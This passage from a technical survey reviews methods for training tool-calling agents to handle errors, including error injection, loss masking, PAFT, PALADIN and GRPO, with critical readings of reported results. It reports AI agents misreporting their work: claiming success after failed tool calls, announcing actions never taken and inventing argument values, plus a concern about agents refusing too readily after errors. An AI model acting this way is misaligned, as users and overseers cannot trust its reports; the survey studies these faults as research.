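DiGiT-TC also generates dialogues in which the user leaves out a detail or asks for something that no tool can do, and the agent has to say so. The error step produces both these dialogues and the ones with corrected calls. In an experiment with 2,000 training examples, removing it lowered the score on BFCL's multi-turn section from 28.5% to 23.8%, a bigger drop than from removing any other component. Most of the drop came from long dialogues (31% to 22%) and ordinary ones (41% to 35%). The score fell by three points on missing parameters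 and one point on missing functions, even though these categories most closely resemble the unclear and impossible requests. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of corrected calls and clarifying questions.

In most injected dialogues, the correction immediately follows the error. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) includes examples with a longer delay, for agents that start calling tools before the user has finished the request. In these examples, a model writes the reasoning behind a premature call, and the agent changes or withdraws the call only after more of the request has arrived. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) instead collects wrong calls from the attempts of the model being trained.

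### Surrounding the right tool with near-duplicates

*Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* (Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber, 2025) describes DiaFORGE, a system that uses text similarity to find similar tools so that the agent can learn to tell them apart, whereas ToolWeave uses it to find a similar tool for the agent to call by mistake.

DiaFORGE comes from the software company SAP, where thousands of business tools differ only slightly. For each dialogue, it picks a target tool and adds the five tools with the most similar names and descriptions. It also picks a type of user, such as an operations manager, and fixes the value of every required argument in advance.

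A simulated user then makes a deliberately vague request that could fit several of the tools. The agent has to ask questions until only one tool fits, and then ask for any missing arguments. In one example, a logistics manager wants help with "transport processes". The agent asks which aspect she means, learns that she wants to review past actions, and requests two ID numbers before calling the tool.

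If the agent picks the wrong tool, the program discards the dialogue. Further checks reject dialogues with a bad format, wrong arguments or irrelevant messages. The remaining 5,000 dialogues contain no wrong calls, and each ends with the correct one, so they include no error messages or recoveries for the model to learn from. Discarding failures probably also removes some of the cases where the tools were hardest to tell apart.

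Hathidara and colleagues fine-tuned six models and tested them on 119 tools from a different source, with a simulated user who responds to whatever the agent says. The table shows the agent's first tool call in each dialogue. "Unwarranted calls" are calls to a tool other than the target.

| Model | Right tool and arguments, before → after (%) | Unwarranted calls per 100 dialogues | Dialogues without a call (%) |
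|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24 → 81 | 14 → 9 | 58 → 5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37 → 86 | 4 → 7 | 57 → 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 21 → 89 | 0 → 3 | 79 → 3 |
| Nemotron-49B | 72 → 89 | 8 → 6 | 8 → 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11 → 79 | 2 → 3 | 88 → 15 |
| GPT-4o (not fine-tuned) | 62 | 2 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (not fine-tuned) | 39 | 3 | 55 |

The gains are large, but they are little evidence that the models got better at telling similar tools apart. Before training, most of these models failed because they never called a tool. Gemma-3-27B called one in only about a fifth of the dialogues, but it always chose the right one. After training, it made far more correct calls and a few unwarranted ones, so it had mainly learned to complete the task.

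Nemotron-49B is more informative because it already called a tool in 92% of dialogues before training. After training, it called the right tool in 92% of dialogues, up from 87%, and got both the tool and the arguments right in 89%, up from 72%. About 5 of the 17 points gained on the second measure therefore came from choosing the right tool more often, and most of the rest came from better arguments.

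The test also resembles the training, because the fine-tuned model takes the agent's place in the same simulation that produced its training dialogues, with a user who first hides the purpose of the request and then the arguments. Nemotron's accuracy stayed between 86% and 89% when other language models played the user, but the conversations kept the same structure. The 70B model's accuracy is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix lists it as 71% instead of 79%.

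Error injection trains an agent in what to do after it makes a wrong call, whereas DiaFORGE trains it to ask before making one. Asking first matters most for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

### Keeping the wrong call out of the loss

Supervised fine-tuning normally computes the loss on everything the agent writes and nothing else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, calls this rule non-negotiable, because a model that learns to predict tool results may invent them instead of calling the tool. But the rule counts the agent's wrong calls towards the loss in the same way as its right ones.

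Suppose each dialogue has three calls and every second dialogue gets a copy with one extra, wrong call. Two originals and one copy then contain nine correct calls and one wrong one, so a model that imitated the data perfectly would get one call in ten wrong. The actual error rate may be lower, because many agents use the most probable output, and the correct call is usually more probable. At the point of injection, however, the original and the copy have the same history but different next calls, and training pushes the model towards both.

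The remedy is to leave the wrong call in the dialogue but exclude it from the loss. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to analyse satellite images, does this by setting *m*ₜ, the factor that decides what counts towards the loss, to 0 for every turn in which the agent causes an error. For the copy with a schema violation, this works out as follows:

| Part of the dialogue | Usual weight in the loss | Weight with the error excluded |
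|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | 0 | 0 |
| The call with `requester_id=1182` | 1 | 0 |
| The error message | 0 | 0 |
| The call with `requester_id="C-1182"` | 1 | 1 |

The wrong call and the error message stay in the model's input while it trains on the correction. If the developer deleted them, the retry would look like an ordinary first attempt, and the model would learn nothing about recovering from errors.

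Several projects exclude errors in this way, but the errors they exclude arose naturally. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, they are failed steps within a larger model's successful attempts. *SWE-Lego* (2026) does the same for agents that repair software and reports that this adds more than two points. It does not exclude errors that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs a test, since the agent can need to see those failures. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning by training the model only on the text that follows a wrong start.

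The practice is less clear for errors that a program inserts. Khandelwal and colleagues describe their injection algorithms and training settings but don't mention excluding the wrong calls. Crouse and colleagues don't mention it either. If both groups followed the usual rule, their models were also trained to make the errors. Hathidara and colleagues have no wrong calls to exclude. The question doesn't arise for a model that only flags errors, such as ToolCritic, because it takes the faulty dialogue as input and doesn't learn to write it.

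*SWE-Lego* finds errors by searching the terminal's output for error messages, and *RS-Claw-Evolution* relies on explicit failures and broken task rules. Either method would probably miss a mistaken $20,140 payment that the system confirmed, and the model would then learn it as correct behavior. Injected errors don't have this problem, because the program that inserts them can record exactly where they are.

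*ROSS* (2026) uses a language model to mark the defective part of each step and excludes only those tokens from the loss. For the wrong payment, this could mean excluding the digits 20140 while still training the agent to choose `make_payment` and name the argument correctly. It could also catch a silent error if the language model detects it.

### Errors that nobody meant to include

Synthetic dialogues contain many unintended errors. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for invented content in 200 dialogues from each of three systems, ToolWeave and the earlier ToolDial and ToolFlow.

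| Dialogues with | ToolWeave (%) | ToolDial (%) | ToolFlow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented tool name | 0 | 30.5 | 5.0 |
| An invented argument name | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| An invented argument value | 20.0 | 4.5 | 46.5 |
| Invented statements by the agent | 0 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| None of these | 80.0 | 46.5 | 16.5 |

ToolWeave has by far the most clean dialogues, but not the fewest invented values. These are over four times as common in its dialogues as in ToolDial's, and still about twice as common after adjusting for ToolDial's dialogues having only half as many calls. The ToolWeave paper says that more than half of the dialogues from earlier systems contain invented arguments, but its own audit doesn't support this. The figure it quotes, about 53%, matches the share of ToolDial dialogues with an error of any kind. Khandelwal and colleagues generated the ToolFlow dialogues with their own version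 of that system, based on its published prompts, instead of using the originals.

One of those ToolFlow dialogues shows why such errors are harmful. A farmer asks the agent to record the boundary of a field. The agent replies that it is doing so but never calls a tool, and the simulated tool returns a success message anyway. A model trained on this dialogue learns that announcing an action is enough. The same habit would lead the support agent to confirm a payment it had never made.

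Developers know where they injected an error and supply feedback and a correction for it, whereas an accidental error usually goes unnoticed and the dialogue continues as if it were correct. Error injection can also duplicate accidental errors, because ToolWeave copies the whole dialogue before altering it. If the original contains a mistaken $20,140 payment, the copy will too, possibly right after an injected schema violation that has been corrected.

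Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, had already found high error rates in two widely used training sets. ToolBench has 125,000 examples based on real web tools, and ToolAlpaca has 4,200 based on simulated ones. An automatic checker built on ChatGPT flagged the following:

| Examples with | ToolBench (%) | ToolAlpaca (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A missing or invented argument value | 47.9 | 33.1 |
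| An unnecessary call | 45.1 | 15.9 |
| A necessary call left out | 33.6 | 13.6 |
| Any error in the request or the calls | 84.0 | 44.8 |

In one example, the user asks for the weather at "a specific location" without naming it, and the reference call looks up San Francisco. An agent that learns from this will invent a missing value when it should ask the user for it.

The checker also made mistakes. A comparison with 50 hand-labelled examples from each set showed that it found 92% of the real argument errors in ToolBench, but only 63% of the errors it flagged there were real. Multiplying the flagged share by 0.63 and dividing by 0.92 corrects the estimate to about 33%. The same correction gives 31% for ToolAlpaca. These figures are rough, but they suggest that nearly a third of the examples in each set had wrong arguments.

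Iskander and colleagues then tested whether removing the errors helps. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, on different parts of ToolBench and measured how many of 420 test requests it fulfilled:

- 10,000 random examples: 35%.
- 10,000 examples that passed every check: 52%.
- 10,000 examples that passed every check and also worked well as a sample solution in a prompt: 54%.
- The original training set of 73,000 examples: 45%.

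So a filtered seventh of the data gave better results than the full set. The researchers had also removed or repaired unclear and impossible requests in the test set, which may have favoured models trained on clean requests. On ToolAlpaca, which had fewer errors to begin with, 2,000 filtered examples gave 55% and the full set 56%, a difference far too small to matter with 100 test requests.

Real conversations are also flawed as training data. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 2,760 replies by human support staff and found that about a quarter of the factual claims were not fully supported by the records available to the agent. Many of the claims may have been true, because staff could see customer data that the agent could not. But a model that imitates such replies learns to state things it cannot look up.

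Filtering can also remove deliberately injected errors. Every dialogue with an injected wrong call contains an unnecessary call, so the checks in *Quality Matters* would reject it. Crouse and colleagues inject errors and then have a language model discard dialogues with invented arguments, which may remove some of the injected errors. It is safer to inject errors after filtering, or to label the deliberate errors for the filter.

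## What supervised fine-tuning on injected errors achieves

A fair test of training on injected errors should compare the model with one trained on as much correct data. Both models should be tested on errors that differ from those in training. They should also be tested on ordinary tasks, because training on failures might make an agent worse when nothing goes wrong. Four studies of supervised fine-tuning meet some of these conditions, but none meets all.

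Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model with and without ToolWeave's last stage, which includes error injection. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call the OpenAgent setting, in which tools, requests and responses change after training. *PALADIN* trained four models to recover from failing tools. In *Beyond Success Rate*, an AAAI 2026 workshop paper, Lewandowska did the same with one older model.

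| Study | Errors in training | Did the test errors resemble them? |
|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Mostly agent errors, plus missing tools | Only in one of four test categories, where a tool is missing |
| Lv and colleagues | Tool faults and tool-list changes | Closely in two of four tests |
| *PALADIN* | Tool faults | Closely in the main test, less so in a second one |
| Lewandowska | Tool faults, including tools withdrawn for good | Yes, the same program produced both |

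Only ToolWeave trains on agent errors, so the other three say little about whether an agent can learn to correct its own wrong calls.

### ToolWeave's gains on BFCL

The table shows the share of BFCL's 800 multi-turn dialogues that three models completed after fine-tuning on dialogues from different systems.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) | Phi-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.25 | 12.50 | 3.12 |
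| ToolDial | 1.75 | 3.75 | 2.00 |
| ToolFlow | 7.50 | 23.50 | 10.12 |
| ToolWeave, written by GPT-OSS-120B | 19.88 | 33.25 | 24.50 |
| ToolWeave, written by GPT-5-mini | 21.12 | 39.75 | 29.50 |

ToolWeave did far better than the earlier systems, but it also has more complicated tools, more detailed plans and many more calls that depend on each other. The table therefore can't show what the injected errors contributed.

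An ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its effect, comes closer. Khandelwal and colleagues removed the post-processing stage from the GPT-OSS-120B version and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The last column below adds a rough 95% range for each gain.

| BFCL category | Without post-processing (%) | With post-processing (%) | Gain (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.5 | 23.0 | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.1 |
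| Missing function | 14.5 | 21.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 to 14.5 |
| Missing parameter | 13.5 | 15.5 | 2.0 | −4.9 to 8.9 |
| Long context | 12.0 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 0.4 to 14.6 |
| All | 13.62 | 19.88 | 6.26 | 2.6 to 9.9 |

The ranges come from the usual formula for sampling error. If a model completes a share *p* of *n* dialogues, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.8 points for a score of 20% on 200 dialogues. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gain in one category has to reach roughly 7 or 8 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

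The overall gain of 50 dialogues out of 800 clearly passes that test, but the gains in single categories are too uncertain to rank. Both models were evaluated on the same dialogues, so the true ranges are probably somewhat narrower. However, the paper gives only one score per setting, and a second training run might produce a different one.

A small gain on missing parameters would make sense, because ToolWeave's error dialogues train the agent to supply a value that was already available, while these BFCL dialogues require it to ask for one.

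### Why error injection can't take all the credit

The stage that Khandelwal and colleagues removed rephrases the user's messages, injects errors, and masks the tool names. Any of these changes could have produced the 6.26-point gain, although they write that it shows the need to simulate errors and recoveries. Masking the names could have helped because a model that relies on descriptions should cope better with BFCL's unfamiliar tools.

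The amount of training may also have differed. ToolWeave adds its altered copies to the original dialogues, so a set with injected errors can be up to twice as large as the set without them. The paper gives the size of each dataset as 3,200 dialogues but doesn't say whether that includes the copies, or how large the two sets in the ablation were. A difference in size could matter because the training was so short. The published settings imply 64 dialogues per update and a single pass through the data, so 3,200 dialogues would give only 50 updates, and 6,400 would give 100.

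A fairer comparison would add rephrased, error-free copies of the same dialogues to the smaller set. If the model trained on injected errors still did better, the errors would explain the improvement. The ablation by Crouse and colleagues has a similar problem, because the error step they removed also produced the dialogues with clarifying questions.

Some of ToolWeave's gains must come from better first attempts rather than better recovery. On CONFETTI, the benchmark with changing goals, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.6% to 36.8% with the GPT-OSS-120B dialogues. On the simpler level of API-Bank, another set of tool dialogues, it rose from 62.9% to 68.9%. Both tests give the model a correct history before each call, so it never has an error of its own to recover from.

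The rest of the ablation shows that the score also depends a lot on ordinary dialogue quality. With post-processing removed, replacing ToolWeave's detailed planner with a simpler one lowered the score from 13.62% to 7.50%. That loss is about as large as the whole effect of post-processing, and it left the model with a lower score than it had before training.

### What an agent learns from clean dialogues

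Lv and colleagues tested perturbations one at a time in a small, controlled environment with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turns a phone number into a name, another turns a name into coordinates, and others return distances or ticket prices. They replaced all place names and phone numbers with random ones so the model couldn't answer from memory. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 error-free tasks of one to six steps.

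After 800 training steps, the model solved 82% of 880 new tasks. The researchers then altered three different tools, one at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the three.

| Change | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning on clean tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 82 |
| The tool's name becomes a random label | 22–23 | 60–68 |
| The description now forbids the tool's old use, and a new tool does the job | 19–23 | 41–57 |
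| The tool returns an error that names its replacement | 23–24 | 49–65 |
| The tool returns an error with a corrected value or setting | 29–30 | 56–59 |
| The tool returns an error without advice, but another route exists | 21–25 | 46–61 |

These figures include tasks that never use the altered tool, so the losses on the affected tasks are larger.

Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to rely on memorised names and to disregard what the tools returned. Their transcripts support this. In one, the distance tool returns an error message that a setting must now be 3 instead of 2. The model generates a comment that gives the change an invented meaning, then calls an unrelated tool. In another, the tool returns a message that it is unavailable, and the model's answer to the user presents 10,343.2 metres as the calculated distance.

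Clean dialogues can teach this habit because every call in them succeeds. The model can predict the next call from the request and the usual order of tools, so it needs to read a tool's response only to copy a value from it.

Clean training still helped the fine-tuned model solve far more altered tasks than the original did, but it made the model worse at recognising when a task had become impossible. The original model refused 12.2% of tasks after a fatal error with no alternative, while the fine-tuned model refused 0.2%.

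The researchers also write that the dependence on names grows as training continues. But in their detailed results, between 200 and 800 steps, the percentage loss from random labels or forbidden uses shrank in four of six cases and grew in two.

The environment probably exaggerates the problem, because the model saw the same 12 tools in thousands of examples and could easily memorise their names. ToolWeave's dialogues cover about 500 tools in 20 fields, so a model trained on them benefits less from memorising any one tool.

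### Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning

The proposed remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), replaces part of the clean data with altered dialogues:

*D*_PAFT = (1 − α) *D*_clean ∪ α · *G*(*D*_clean)

*D*_clean is the original training set, *G* is a program that alters dialogues, and α is the share of altered dialogues, normally 0.3. Training otherwise stays the same, including the number of steps, so PAFT avoids the main doubt about ToolWeave's comparison. The program *G* makes three kinds of change:

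- **Environmental feedback perturbation** puts an unexpected response after a correct call. The tool might say that it is obsolete and name a replacement. The agent then makes the corrected call and gets the original result.
- **Solvability boundary perturbation** returns a fatal error when no other tool can do the job. The dialogue ends with the agent explaining that it can't complete the task.
- **Symbolic representation perturbation** rewrites the names and descriptions of tools, without changing what they do.

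The first two inject tool faults, although a message about an obsolete tool also indicates that the tool list has changed. The third perturbs the tool list. None of them inserts a wrong call by the agent. The first call in each altered dialogue was correct given what the agent knew, so it can safely count towards the loss.

The next table gives results after 800 steps. The first three numeric columns show how far accuracy falls below the clean baseline when a tool changes, and the last column shows how often the model refuses an impossible task.

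| Training data | Old name, new meaning | Error names a replacement | Reversed order of tools | Refusal after a fatal error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| With fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| With rewritten tool names | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| With all three (PAFT) | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

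PAFT nearly eliminated the performance loss when an error message named a replacement tool, and it raised the refusal rate from almost zero to almost 100%. Each part of the training data mainly fixed its own kind of failure. Only the dialogues with fatal errors taught the model to refuse, and only those with unexpected feedback taught it to follow a message about a replacement. However, training on unexpected feedback also reduced the performance loss from a changed meaning by 20 points.

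Several baseline figures should be read with caution. Lv and colleagues call the first three columns differences in accuracy, but the clean-trained model's figures for a changed meaning match the percentage of accuracy lost with the ticket-price tool alone. Accuracy with that tool was 40.8%, which is 50.4% below 82.3%. The −45.3 doesn't match the detailed results for the same test, where the model lost between 21% and 41% of its accuracy, depending on the tool. PAFT's improvement on that test may therefore be smaller than the 40 points in the table.

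The column for reversed order seems to contain results from a different test. At every stage of training, its figures for the clean-trained model match the accuracy that model lost when the researchers turned the place-finding tools into medical ones. In the detailed results, reversing the tool order cut accuracy by 52%, not 28%. If the column does show the switch to medical tools, the improvement from rewritten names is less surprising, because that switch gives every tool a new name.

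### Whether the training carries over to other errors

Training on an error message and then testing on a similar one mostly shows that the model can learn the response. Two of PAFT's tests are of this kind, since messages about replacement tools and about fatal errors without alternatives appear in both the training data and the tests. Lv and colleagues say they generated the perturbations without knowing the variations in the test set. That may rule out identical wording, but the situations and the correct responses are the same.

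The test with an old name and a new meaning is more informative. In training, the rewritten tools had unfamiliar names but did the same job as before, whereas in this test a tool with a familiar name did a different job. A model that had only memorised more names for each tool would still fail, so the drop in the loss from 50.4 to 14.9 suggests that the model had started to use the descriptions.

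Lv and colleagues also replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service and trained new models on its responses. The model trained on clean data failed in much the same ways, so the diagnosis doesn't depend entirely on simulated responses. They report no results for PAFT with the real service.

In Lewandowska's study, a program intercepted tool calls and replaced some of the results with faults, such as timeouts, malformed data or a notice that the tool no longer existed. The same program supplied the faults for training and testing, so the study doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar fault.

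*PALADIN* gives no clear numerical evidence for its claim that its agents also recover from errors they have never seen. The scores it reports for unseen errors are almost all identical to those for its main test, which uses faults from its own collection. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has a recovery rate of 79.8% and a task success rate of 78.7% in both sets of scores.

A second test gives somewhat better evidence. It uses requests from ToolReflect, an earlier project on correcting tool calls, and lets errors arise as the agent works instead of inserting them. Llama-3.1-8B completed 71.3% of these tasks after PALADIN's training, compared with 41.2% for a version trained only on successful dialogues. However, the PALADIN-trained model could also consult a list of recovery instructions during the test, so the effect of training is hard to isolate.

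### Recovering from a fault and finishing the task

*PALADIN* has by far the largest training set of the four studies, with about 50,000 dialogues. GPT-5 continued each faulty dialogue from the point of failure, following handwritten recovery strategies. For example, it might retry after a timeout, check the arguments after a "Bad request" message, or stop when the user lacks permission.

The loss, *L*_SFT + λ*L*_rec, gives these recoveries extra weight. The first term is the ordinary loss on successful dialogues, the second covers only the text marked as recovery, and λ sets the second term's weight.

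When a tool fails during the test, the agent also looks up the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and follows the matching instructions. The paper reports results without this lookup, so readers can roughly separate its effect from the effect of training. The table shows the share of tasks completed in the main test.

| Model | Trained on successes only (%) | Trained on faults, no lookup (%) | Lookup without training on faults (%) | Both (%) |
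|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 57.4 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.4 | 66.3 | 72.4 | 79.5 |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 56.8 | 70.9 | 62.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 78.7 |
| Average | 55.5 | 59.3 | 69.0 | 79.5 |

Training on faults raised the average by less than 4 points compared with training on successes, and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse. The lookup helped three of the four models much more, even though the agents in the third column could consult the recovery instructions only 70% of the time. Training still helped when combined with the lookup, perhaps because the trained models followed the instructions better. The paper doesn't say whether the training sets in the first two columns were the same size.

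The difference in recovery rate was larger. Without the lookup, the rate averaged 66% after training on faults and 42% after training on successes. Agents can recover from more faults without finishing many more tasks because PALADIN counts stopping gracefully as a recovery. Stopping is the right response when a customer's permissions don't allow an action, but it leaves the task undone.

Training on faults didn't make the agents more honest either. Without the lookup, three of the four models trained on faults claimed success after a failure more often than their counterparts trained on successes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of failures that it reported as successes rose from 35% to 43%.

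GPT-5 also simulated the tools during the test and graded the agents against guidelines on the expected recovery. The model that wrote the training examples therefore also judged whether the agents had followed the approach in those examples. A different grader, or a program that checked the final state of a database, would give more independent evidence.

Lewandowska found a larger effect without any lookup. ToolLLaMA-7B completed 75.8% of tasks with working tools and 52.1% when each call had a 30% chance of a fault. Fine-tuning on faults and correct responses raised the completion rate with faults to 62.3%, which closes about two fifths of the gap. Telling the original model to reason about each tool's output before continuing raised the rate from 52.1% to 55.8%.

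Faults increased the fine-tuned model's average number of steps by 26%, compared with 44% for the original model, so it wasn't just repeating calls until one worked.

However, these results are weak evidence. The paper doesn't state how many examples the model was trained on, and it has no comparison model given the same amount of extra clean training. One of its tables lists the ways agents mishandle faults, as shares of all injected faults, and the shares add up to 100%. That would mean no agent recovered from any fault, but the paper reports recovery rates of 28–59% for the original models.

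### What the training might cost

ToolWeave provides the best evidence that learning to expect errors does not make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Its post-processing raised the score by 8.5 points in BFCL's base category, which contains only ordinary tasks.

The other studies leave the question open. Lewandowska reports only that the fine-tuned model took slightly more steps on tasks without faults, 4.7 instead of 4.5. *PALADIN* includes fault-free tasks in its test but doesn't report them separately in its main results.

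Lv and colleagues don't report PAFT's accuracy on unaltered tasks. After 200 steps, its accuracy on tasks with a changed tool was 28.6% above the clean baseline. That figure makes sense only if the baseline is the accuracy of the clean-trained model at the same stage, which solved 66% of unaltered tasks, not PAFT's own. If so, PAFT solved about 84% of the tasks with a changed tool after 200 steps and 79% after 800, so it became slightly less robust with longer training.

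Training on injected errors may also make agents refuse too often. Lv and colleagues measured refusals only on impossible tasks, so an agent that gave up after every error message would score 100%.

When an error message named a replacement tool, the PAFT model usually went on to solve the task, so it didn't refuse after every error. The model trained only on fatal errors did slightly better on this test than the model trained on clean data.

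But an error message that names the replacement tool makes the decision easy. If `get_ticket_details` returned only "unavailable", an agent that had learned to treat that message as final would turn the customer away instead of trying `search_ticket`. Lv and colleagues had a suitable test for this, in which a tool fails without suggesting an alternative but the task can still be completed another way. They ran it on the clean-trained model but report no results for PAFT.

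### How much error data to mix in

Studies differ widely on how much of the training data should contain errors. PAFT works best with 30% error data, within the range that Lv and colleagues tried, whereas 80% of the dialogues in *PALADIN* contain a failure. ToolWeave's altered copies make up at most half of its training set.

Error dialogues take the place of examples of ordinary work, and most calls in normal use succeed, so there is an argument for keeping their share of the training data low. The argument for a high share is that the model must see enough examples of each kind of failure, and there are many kinds that need different responses. *PALADIN* keeps 20% of its dialogues clean to preserve the model's ability to do ordinary work.

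Lv and colleagues compared three shares after 800 steps.

| Share of altered dialogues | Old name, new meaning | Error names a replacement | Reversed order of tools | Refusal after a fatal error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6.9 | −7.7 | −15.8 | 90.4 |
| 30% | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| 40% | −5.3 | −7.8 | −11.1 | 96.4 |

They attribute the slight decline at 40% to a conflict between learning normal tasks and learning to handle anomalies. But on 880 tasks, two scores near 80% can differ by almost 4 points by chance, so the differences between 30% and 40% in the first three columns could be noise. The evidence that 20% is too low is somewhat stronger, particularly for refusals.

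The 30% in PAFT and the 80% in *PALADIN* may be less contradictory than they look, because the datasets differ in size. A fifth of *PALADIN*'s 50,000 dialogues are clean, and those 10,000 outnumber PAFT's entire training set. If a model needs a certain number of clean examples to learn the ordinary task, a large dataset can provide them even when they make up a much smaller share of the data.

The mix of errors in the training data matters more than their total share. Changing that share between 20% and 40% moved the score for replacement tools by at most 2.5 points, but leaving out the dialogues with unexpected feedback while keeping the share at 30% lowered the score by about 30 points. Likewise, the refusal rate stayed above 90% at every share tested but fell to about 2% without the dialogues that contained fatal errors.

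The mix also determines what the model does after an ambiguous message. If 900 of 1,000 training dialogues with the message "unavailable" end in a refusal and the other 100 continue with another tool, a model that can't tell the cases apart will usually refuse. Adding 10,000 clean dialogues reduces the share of error data from 100% to 9%, but refusals after that message still outnumber switches to another tool nine to one.

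## Reinforcement learning on perturbed and failed calls

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the model can practise with altered tools or start from a call that has just failed.

### How GRPO compares attempts

Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced the method for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes *G* attempts at the same task, and a program gives each attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. Training then works with each attempt's advantage, which measures how it compares with the rest of the group:

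*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + δ)

The mean and standard deviation cover only that group, and the small constant δ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase

*J*(θ) = E[(1/*G*) Σᵢ min(ρᵢ*Â*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Â*ᵢ) − β*D*_KL]

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The clip function removes the incentive to change ρᵢ by more than ε in one update, and the last term penalises drifting far from a reference model.

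Suppose a customer asks to pay $201.40 and the model makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Charges $201.40 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Charges $20,140 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Searches for tickets again | 0 | −0.58 |
| Confirms the payment without a call | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 and the others get −0.25/0.43. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these values depend on how one computes the standard deviation. With the version that divides by *G* − 1, the advantages would be +1.5 and −0.5.

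If all four attempts charge $20,140, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The update then changes the model only through the penalty for drifting. When a model always makes the same mistake, the reward therefore does not make the mistake less likely, however serious it is. The advantages are also 0 when all four attempts succeed or all earn the same partial credit.

This matters for error recovery because small models rarely recover. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*. With *p* = 5%, that is 19% for groups of four and 34% for groups of eight. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the same problem in reasoning tasks, where most attempts at hard questions score 0.

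Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, saw the effect in agents that plan trips within a budget. A 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 25.9% of test tasks when trained on 1,000 hard requests, and on 49.9% when trained on 1,000 requests of mixed difficulty. They also tried DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards. It raised a 1.5B model's success rate from 30% to 37%, but a 7B model did better with ordinary GRPO (63%, against 58% with DAPO).

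Dividing by the standard deviation gives successes more weight in groups where nearly all attempts fail, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.6, compared with 1.0 for each success when half of them succeed. A rare success therefore gets a large weight whether the agent recovered from the error or made a lucky guess.

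GRPO also usually gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent makes a wrong call, corrects it and finishes the task, a reward for the final result reinforces the wrong call along with the correction. Developers can exclude the wrong call from the loss in supervised fine-tuning, but in RL they have to penalise it through the reward or move it into the prompt.

### AgentRobustBench

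Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a test of perturbed tool calls, *AgentRobustBench*, and then trained a model on some of the perturbations. The same work also appears under the title *When Simulation Lies*, where the test is named RobustBench-TC, so citations of the two are not independent evidence.

Zhou and colleagues built the test from 199 single-turn tasks in five older benchmarks, including BFCL and API-Bank. They applied 22 perturbations to these tasks, which gave 3,522 altered cases, and tested 21 models, including two they had trained themselves. Most of the perturbations correspond to a bug report about real agent software.

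| Group | Number of perturbations | What changes | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors or rewording in the request, or reworded tool and argument descriptions | Under 5 |
| Action | 6 | A second tool with the same name but missing or wrong details, or several related tools | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | 6 | Misleading names and descriptions that concern a tool's cost or speed | About 40 |
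| Transition | 6 | The first call returns a timeout, rate limit, authentication error, server error, malformed response or schema error | About 30 |

"Reward" here means information about which tool is cheaper or faster, not the reward in RL. In the support agent, the operator might add a tool called `search_ticket_Fast` whose description lists a longer response time than `search_ticket` has. Models tended to rely on the name rather than the stated time. The first three groups change the text the model sees before its call, and the fourth injects tool faults. None of the four groups adds a wrong call to the dialogue.

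Larger models were not reliably more robust. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to runtime faults and Qwen3-8B lost 29.

The two largest losses partly reflect the scoring. In two of the six "reward" perturbations, the only accepted tool has an abbreviated name. In one published example, the request is for the capital of Brazil. The model calls `country_info.capital`, which is on the tool list and fits the request, but the benchmark accepts only the added tool `cou_info.cap`. The request as printed doesn't mention cost or speed. No model got more than 22% of the cases in these two perturbations right, and they make up about two fifths of the "reward" group.

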